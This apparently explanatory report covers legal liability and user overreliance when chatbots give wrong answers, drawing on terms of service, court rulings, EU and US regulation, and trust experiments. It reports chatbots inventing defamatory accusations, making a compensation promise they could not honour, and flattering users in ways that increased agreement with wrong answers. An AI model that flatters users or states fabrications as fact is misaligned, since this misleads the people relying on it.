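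The advertising has a different tone. In November 2026 Microsoft described Copilot on its website as "AI built to help you get things done". Google once advertised Gemini's double-check button as "Built-in fact checking". OpenAI published Astra's scores on questions from clinicians and sells a version of ChatGPT to hospitals, but says in its service terms that people aren't meant to use its products to diagnose or treat illness.

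The companies have a reasonable case for refusing to guarantee answers. The same chatbot helps with poems, tax and chemotherapy, and the company can't know what a user will do with an answer. A wrong dose does no harm in a crime novel but could kill a patient. A subscription of $20 a month also couldn't pay for insurance against every loss a wrong answer might cause. Anthropic says in its terms that it wouldn't offer its services without these limits, and that it puts the disclaimers in capital letters "to make sure that you see" them.

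Critics can answer that the companies profit from the reliance their terms forbid. A chatbot is useful largely because it saves people from looking things up, and a user who checked every answer would lose much of that benefit. F-Secure found that some users have no reliable source to check against. The terms also make users responsible for the accuracy of text even though users can't see how the model produced it.

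The companies' argument justifies refusing a general guarantee, but not refusing narrower promises. LexisNexis promised that its linked legal citations were real. A chatbot company could promise that every quotation in an answer appears on the linked page, which software can check easily. It could also publish an error rate for ordinary questions with each new model. None of the four sets of consumer terms contains such a promise.

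### Whether people read the terms

Very few people seem to read contracts like these. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part. The study predates chatbots, but there is little reason to expect chatbot users to read more. OpenAI's terms are roughly 3,000 words long, which takes about 12 minutes to read, and they incorporate other documents, including the service terms. People accept them just by using ChatGPT. Microsoft treats people who use Copilot as having agreed to two contracts, even if they don't log in.

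The Copilot episode supports this. Microsoft's sentence about entertainment had been public for five months before it drew wide attention, and a similar one had been public since 2023. Some people must have read it earlier, but too few, or too few who cared, for it to become news.

Many users understand their broad position under the terms without reading them, perhaps helped by the warning near the chat box. The F-Secure and DRCF surveys found that most chatbot users accept that checking answers is their job, and that few people in Britain expect compensation for an AI tool's mistake. Users are much less likely to know the details, such as the $100 cap or the promise to cover a company's legal costs. Not knowing about OpenAI's arbitration clause probably hurts them most, because a new user has only 30 days to opt out, and a person who first reads the terms after losing money will usually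 be too late.

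## What courts and statutes say about wrong answers

A company's terms of service bind only the people who accept them. What someone can claim for a wrong answer depends largely on how it harmed them. An airline passenger won compensation based on a promise in an answer from the airline's chatbot, and two German publishers won an order against false statements about them. As of December 2026, no court seems to have made the developer of a general chatbot pay a user who simply acted on a wrong answer.

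### When a business's own chatbot is wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after traveling. Moffatt paid full price, applied within a week and didn't get the refund.

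In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

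Air Canada relied on contract terms in its tariff but didn't supply a copy, and it might have done better if it had. The case may also have little to do with large language models. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably gave prewritten replies. The reasoning would apply to either kind of chatbot, but it depends on the airline describing its own fares. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares is relying on OpenAI, which doesn't set them and warns next to the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

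### Walters v. OpenAI

People defamed by a chatbot usually haven't agreed to any terms with the company, so it can't hold them to a promise to check the chatbot's answers. But warnings to the reader still helped OpenAI in the American case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT gave an accurate summary when he pasted in parts of the complaint, but when he supplied only a link, it replied that it couldn't open it. After repeated attempts, it falsely wrote that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl was on the group's board and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made the accusation up.

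A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the court's three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's disclaimers and ChatGPT's warning that it couldn't read the document. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted suffering no damage.

Of the court's rulings, the one on fault probably matters most to other developers. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done in OpenAI's place, while OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was negligent in itself. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every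 false statement, however careful the company had been. A company's general work to reduce errors can therefore protect it in court even if nobody checked the disputed answer.

The Walters case is a weaker test of warnings because the only person who read the chatbot's answer knew the subject and soon found out the truth. The court would have faced a much harder question if an employer had believed such an accusation and turned Walters down for a job.

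### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026 two German publishers found Google's AI Overviews linking them to scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publisher's online shop. The overviews began with "Yes", then described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. They had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

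In LG München I (2026), the judgment of 28 May in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements. German courts have been lenient with ordinary search engines because they only help people find what others have written and couldn't operate if they had to vet every page. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview was different because it evaluates sources and writes new sentences in its own structure, and because people can use the internet well without it. The overviews in this case also included claims that none of the linked pages contained.

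Google argued that users could follow the links, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement is liable for it even if readers could disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense without the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

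The judges found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable, so they didn't have to decide what effect a prominent warning would have had. Accounts that describe the ruling as a rejection of Google's warning are therefore not quite right, though the judges' reasoning suggests that a prominent warning might not have helped much. Becker and Hill (2026), in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"*, expect search companies to try caveats anyway.

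The case differs from Walters's mainly in that the publishers didn't have to prove fault. They wanted an order to stop the statements, and German law allows such an order no matter how careful the defendant was. Walters sued for defamation, which in Georgia requires proof of at least negligence. Google can now be fined up to €250,000 each time it breaks the Munich order, but the publishers received no compensation.

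The court also thought Google could have checked the overviews by comparing them with the pages they drew on. That would have caught this error, but as a general filter it would also flag true claims that the cited pages don't mention. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check only after a complaint. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and three weeks later Google was still asking for more information.

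### Google's appeal and other pending cases

Google said in June that it would appeal, as reported in Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) and Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). No decision on the appeal seems to have appeared by early December. The order is an interim injunction, so these proceedings can't go beyond the higher regional court. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may reach the question sooner through a case from Hamm. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists that case alongside rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg.

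Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging on holding companies responsible for what their AI writes. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided in a trademark case that Google merely provides the technical conditions for AI summaries (Beckmann, 2026). A perfume maker had objected to summaries comparing its brands with cheap imitations. It had to show that Google used the brand in Google's own commercial communication, so the two rulings can both be right.

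In the United States, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He alleges that Google's older chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable, only that his allegations, if true, could support a claim. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. The judge thought it too early to rule out that allegation, but the chatbot's statement is poor evidence for it because chatbots can misrepresent how they work.

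American companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is unclear whether the law covers hallucinations, because the company's own model writes them. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar dispute in Canada, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

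### Users who act on a wrong answer

Suppose a British user has to pay a penalty because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for a paper tax return. The user could try to sue for negligence, misrepresentation or a defective product.

To win a negligence claim, the user would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A wrong date doesn't prove carelessness, because even a carefully built model makes mistakes. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks courts should focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the false output. The taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements of English law. Courts in Britain and the US are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence unless the two sides have a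 special relationship. The company would also argue that the user ignored its warning.

Moffatt's misrepresentation claim succeeded because Air Canada was responsible for the fare information its website gave customers. The taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" helps a company argue that it only passes on output. Advertising could undermine that argument, because a vendor that promises citations "100%" free of hallucinations, as LexisNexis did, has done more than pass on output.

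Product liability can spare the user from proving carelessness, but courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable for the book's contents. Chatbots are harder to classify because the same company builds the software and generates the text. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a later lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect". Both cases involve harm from long, emotionally charged conversations, which is easier to blame on design than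 harm from a single factual error.

The closest case to the tax example comes from China. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company. It also held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault, and that the user hadn't shown any loss.

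People who rely on a professional are in a better position because, according to the taskforce, professionals can be negligent if they fail to check AI output. A client who loses a case because of an invented citation may therefore have a good claim against the lawyer, even though the lawyer would struggle to recover anything from OpenAI.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, now counts as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Developers replace their models every few months, so the rules should soon cover most chatbots in use in Europe.

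An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product and how people can be expected to use it, so a warning helps the company's case but isn't decisive. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

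The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. It doesn't cover bad advice that costs only money, such as advice that leads to a tax penalty or a failed investment, because the preamble excludes "pure economic loss". National law may still allow a claim for these losses. Lost wages can qualify under the directive if they result from an injury.

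Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose and the user ends up in hospital. The new directive covers this kind of harm, but its preamble also says that information is not a product. A health column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

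OpenAI could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could reply that the defect is in the software that generated it, and that the directive covers software. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the newspaper only published a person's error, while the chatbot's main function is to compose answers. No court has decided the question yet.

### Whether liability leads to more checking

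De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use a mathematical model to ask who should pay. In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one with advice from an AI. The AI's information is sound and its advice is right with probability *p*. Otherwise the advice is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. The doctor can pay for a check that exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can pay to raise *p*, but doctors can't see whether it has.

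A doctor who is liable for harm to the patient checks the AI's answer whenever checking is worth its cost to society. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because doctors won't pay extra for accuracy they can't observe. If the developer is liable, it improves the AI until the cost of a little more accuracy reaches *qH*/2, where *q* is the chance that the risky treatment would do harm and *H* is the size of that harm. The doctor then risks only a damaged reputation and often stops checking. If the developer expects the doctor to check, it stops improving the AI sooner, when that cost reaches (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, because a share *m* of its errors will never reach a patient.

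In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor. It goes wrong 30% of the time, causing a loss of 20 to the patient and 4 to the doctor's reputation. Checking the AI's advice reduces the doctor's payoff by 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Here the paper's formulas imply that a liable doctor checks encouraging advice when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Below that range the doctor picks the safe treatment regardless, and above it checking isn't worth the trouble. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor never checks, whatever the value of *p*.

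De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making users liable can be the better rule only when it gets them to check the AI's output. Once the technology is accurate enough, they conclude, developers should be liable instead.

In the model, when users bear all the harm themselves, as with the tax penalty, the result is the same as if the law had made them liable. They have a reason to check the answer, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. Real developers do invest in it, partly because they compete on it. The model also assumes that users have a realistic idea of how accurate the AI is. Someone who believes that a company's staff have already reviewed the answer may not check it, even when a lot of money is at stake.

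De Chiara and colleagues also find that if everyone could observe the AI's accuracy, holding users liable would lead developers to invest the right amount. This is an argument for requiring companies to publish reliable error rates, which current laws mostly don't do.

### Whether an authority has to approve a chatbot

A company can release a general chatbot in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without the kind of official approval a new drug needs, and no authority there has to certify that the chatbot's answers are accurate. Software sold for diagnosing disease may need clearance as a medical device, but OpenAI says in its terms that its products aren't meant for diagnosis.

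China comes closest to an approval system. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules also require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, companies must test the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. But the test mainly covers forbidden political content, discrimination and similar harms, so registration doesn't show how often a chatbot gets facts wrong.

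Several laws do require companies to test their models or publish information about them.

| Law | In force | What developers have to do | Error rate for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
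| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Document testing for regulators; publish a summary of training data; test the most powerful models for systemic risks | No public figure required |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act has a similar focus. Neither law requires a company to measure how often its chatbot gets everyday facts wrong, such as a tax deadline.

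EU law addresses accuracy more directly. Developers of general-purpose models must document their evaluation results and give them to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish them. The AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which their instructions must state. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't in that category. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

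Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Bills before the US Congress

Americans may eventually get something like the approval system that some already think exists. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

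Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. De Chiara and colleagues analyze a similar form of developer liability. All three bills are aimed mainly at dangerous models, so a chatbot with federal approval could still get a tax deadline wrong.

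### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can already act against companies that mislead people about their products. The law it enforces bans unfair or deceptive practices, including claims likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A company can't correct a false headline claim with a disclaimer in small print.

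The FTC has used this power against smaller AI companies for their accuracy claims. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that testing showed 53% accuracy on general text.

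These cases concerned what the companies claimed about their products. A wrong answer from a chatbot isn't necessarily deceptive, particularly if the company has said plainly that the chatbot makes mistakes. Falsely claiming to check every answer would put a company at much greater legal risk than admitting that it checks none.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law.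 Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

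## Experiments on whether mistaken beliefs cause overreliance

Someone who thinks a company has already checked a chatbot's answer has less reason to check it again. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight Americans what they would make of a chatbot that showed how confident it was. A 23-year-old said that if it showed high confidence, she would know "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Her reasoning is sensible if the answer really was checked, but otherwise she will accept mistakes she could have caught.

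No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by telling some users that a person had checked a chatbot's answer and then recording whether they checked it themselves. Experiments that changed other beliefs about AI systems have usually changed people's opinions more easily than their behavior.

### When a mistaken belief leads to a bad decision

Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and always catches an error, while an uncaught error costs $50. If the chance of an error is *p*, skipping the check costs 50*p* dollars on average, so checking is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. Someone who believes the chance is 1% expects to lose only $0.50 and skips the check. If the true chance is 9%, the share of AI Overviews that were wrong in Oumi's test, that person loses $4.50 on average to save $1.

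People can make this mistake even if they know how often models get things wrong. They may correctly think that the model gets 9% of answers wrong, but assume that the company's staff catch eight out of every nine errors, leaving 1% of answers wrong.

A false belief doesn't always lead to a bad decision. In the table, only the cost of an uncaught error changes. Checking still costs 1, and the person still believes that 1% of answers are wrong when 9% are.

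| Question | Cost of an uncaught error | Checking pays above | What the person does | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release year | 5 | 20% | Skips the check | Skip |
| A tax deadline | 50 | 2% | Skips the check | Check |
| A drug dose | 500 | 0.2% | Checks | Check |

The belief causes harm only in the middle row, although a person who thought that no errors got through would skip checking the drug dose too. An experiment with trivial questions could easily find that beliefs have no effect on checking, even if they greatly affect whether people check tax deadlines.

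### Telling people what kind of thing a chatbot is

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. In the first experiment, with 470 American adults, people who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions (an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups). But they didn't trust the models' output more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video.

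Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half had a contradiction in the explanation.

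People chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, and the videos made almost no difference. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The machine video seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. Among those who watched it, agreement fell from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for inconsistent ones, compared with 85% to 62% across all participants.

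This is only weak evidence against the claim about hidden checks. The videos changed beliefs about whether a model has something like a mind, which people can revise without changing their estimate of how often it is wrong. Theta's answers had no sources to open, so the experiment measured agreement with the answers rather than checking.

Researchers at MIT and Arizona State University changed beliefs about a chatbot's motives instead. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a chatbot for mental health support. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

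Eighty-eight percent of people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. The first group also rated its mental health advice as more effective, and their conversations became more positive over time. So a description can change how people treat a chatbot, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone followed bad advice.

The 44% may be low because people could compare the warning with the chatbot's replies and see little sign of malice. They would have no such way to test a claim that staff had reviewed its answers, so they might believe a false claim about review for longer than one about motives.

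### Labels that vouch for an AI system

Studies of certification labels come closer to testing beliefs about checking. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some participants saw a label for "trustworthy AI". The label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (128 people) and by 2.2 points in the second (232 people), or 2.5 if it also listed the requirements for trustworthy AI.

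The researchers had recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. In their third experiment, with a sample of 846 people meant to represent the UK population, the effect shrank to between 0.5 and 0.75 points. Even this may overstate the effect, because the comparison group read that their system had not received a label, which could have made them view it less favorably.

Other results are mixed. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a survey of 302 people, also found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants were keenest on seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood those seals least. In *The impact of labeling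 automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly change how they judged specific situations.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 participants in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choose how much of it to let an adviser invest. Three groups had an AI adviser. One read nothing about its quality, another read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organization, had certified it, and the third read that the company had proved mathematically that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

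| Adviser | Average trust (out of 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant, but people's choices varied so much that the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect. Based on the overall spread of choices, the 95% range for the difference between the proven adviser and the one with no assurance runs from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The money was also imaginary, and the text about the certified adviser warned that certification didn't ensure it worked correctly. That warning is accurate for many certificates, but it may have canceled out the reassurance.

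These labels are all assurances about a system as a whole, as a company's tests before release are, and not about a particular answer. The participants also had nothing to check, since an applicant can't look up whether MyJob was right to reject them. A stronger intention to use MyJob therefore doesn't mean that the same person would skip checking a chatbot's answer about a tax deadline.

### How accurate people think answers are

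People who overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers will check too few of them, whatever the reason for their mistake. People often do overestimate it, but the evidence suggests that the text of the answers causes this at least as much as beliefs about the company do.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople read answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers for validity and trustworthiness, and were similarly willing to act on them. Beliefs about checks at AI companies can't explain this result, since the readers didn't know that AI was involved. Some may have assumed that a doctor had written everything they read.

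Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants similarly could spot bad arguments in Theta's answers but couldn't tell when a well-argued answer was false. Contradictions reduced agreement by about 23 points, while participants were no less likely to agree with a wrong answer than with a right one.

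Most users know that chatbots make mistakes. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly, and 81% remembered getting false or inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. Asked whether they assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise, respondents were neutral on average. But knowing that some answers are wrong doesn't help users much if they can't tell which ones.

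### Users with a chatbot and a search engine

Many experiments give people only a chatbot, although in everyday life they can also check other sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people check a chatbot's answers. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for half the questions. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

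Nearly three-quarters of the 199 participants looked at ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether participants checked it, but they searched more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. One participant who used ChatGPT all day wrote, "so I kind of blindly trust it". This correlation is some of the best evidence that beliefs affect checking, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Yazan and colleagues call what they measured existing trust, but they measured it after the six questions. Participants who had just found two or three mistakes in the chatbot's answers may have reported lower trust as a result.

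The split between people who always check and people who never do could reflect habit, or it could reflect a careful decision about whether checking was worthwhile. All six questions had the same stakes, so someone who weighed that decision carefully would also have made the same choice every time. Participants earned £12.50 an hour, or about 21 pence a minute, plus a small accuracy reward of 10 pence per question. On money alone, never checking was the better decision, because a one-minute search took time worth more than the reward it could earn.

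Checking didn't reliably help, either. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, although those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so searching was probably less useful than it would be for finding a tax deadline. But *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) also found no evidence that more extensive checking led people to the right answer on health questions, especially difficult ones.

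In the example at the start of this section, a check always catches an error. If it catches only half of errors, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 4% instead of 2%. Some people who skip checks may have correctly concluded that they wouldn't know which to believe if another source contradicted the chatbot.

### Other reasons people don't check

Convenience is the simplest alternative explanation, since checking uses up some of the time a chatbot saves. Yet the users in Warren and colleagues' survey were close to neutral on whether fact-checking AI takes too much time, averaging 2.92 out of 5. F-Secure's users also seldom gave time as a reason, though people may not like to admit to laziness. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would click on a source unless she was in a rush. Convenience probably matters most when someone is already inclined to believe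 the answer.

There is stronger experimental evidence that fluent wording causes overreliance, from the medical answers and from Theta. Yazan and colleagues also cite work by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which chatbot users felt confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable". Tone seems to matter too. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When it was wrong, these participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of people with the neutral version. Both groups checked about equally often, so the friendliness affected their final choice. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions.

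People often skip checks because little is at stake, and those skipped checks are no cause for concern. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said an important or high-stakes subject motivates them to check. In their experiment with 5,151 people, participants were skeptical of medical answers regardless of what the chatbot displayed about its confidence or sources. This fits the table above, in which people with a false belief still check when an error would have very serious consequences.

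Past success is harder to separate from mistaken beliefs, because it causes some of them. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, participants later learned whether their investment had gained or lost money. That news changed their trust substantially, while the certificate and the mathematical proof had not. Bad experiences can also prompt checking. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a small survey, the triggers users named most often were mathematical errors and invented references. Someone who has had fifty good answers about recipes may reasonably expect the next recipe to be good too, but those answers are much weaker evidence that the chatbot will be right about tax. A person who trusts it on tax because of the recipes can overestimate its accuracy without any belief about who checks it.

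### People who distrust chatbots and still use them

Some people may use chatbots despite doubting their answers, which would suggest that trust is not the main reason people use them. KFF's *Most Who Use Artificial Intelligence Doubt AI Chatbots Provide Accurate Health Information* (2024) reported a June 2024 poll in which 56% of American AI users were not confident that chatbots give accurate health information, while 17% of all adults used them for health information at least once a month. These figures don't prove that the same people doubted chatbots and used them, because some of the 17% must have come from the confident minority. The poll is also more than two years old, and both the products and people's opinions have probably changed.

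People who doubt a chatbot can still use it without overrelying on it, for example by asking it for the name of a condition and then reading about the condition on a hospital's website. Doubt also doesn't always change what people do with an answer. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warnings lowered people's opinion of a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how much it influenced them.

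Relying on a chatbot also doesn't have to leave people badly informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with 2,858 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. In the main comparison, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

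Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. Research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than the search engine to about 50% more effective, so "as effectively" is a little stronger than the data allow. But the experiment would have detected a very large harm to political knowledge. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

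In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. People who used either version were no worse informed than people who used the ordinary one. The models were from 2024 and mostly couldn't search the web, so current models would probably do better on recent events.

The experiment shows that relying on a chatbot can be a reasonable choice, at least for subjects that the models' training data covers extensively. It doesn't show that people caught the errors they saw, because a chatbot that is usually right will improve average knowledge even if everybody believes all of its mistakes.

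### How much a belief in hidden checks can explain

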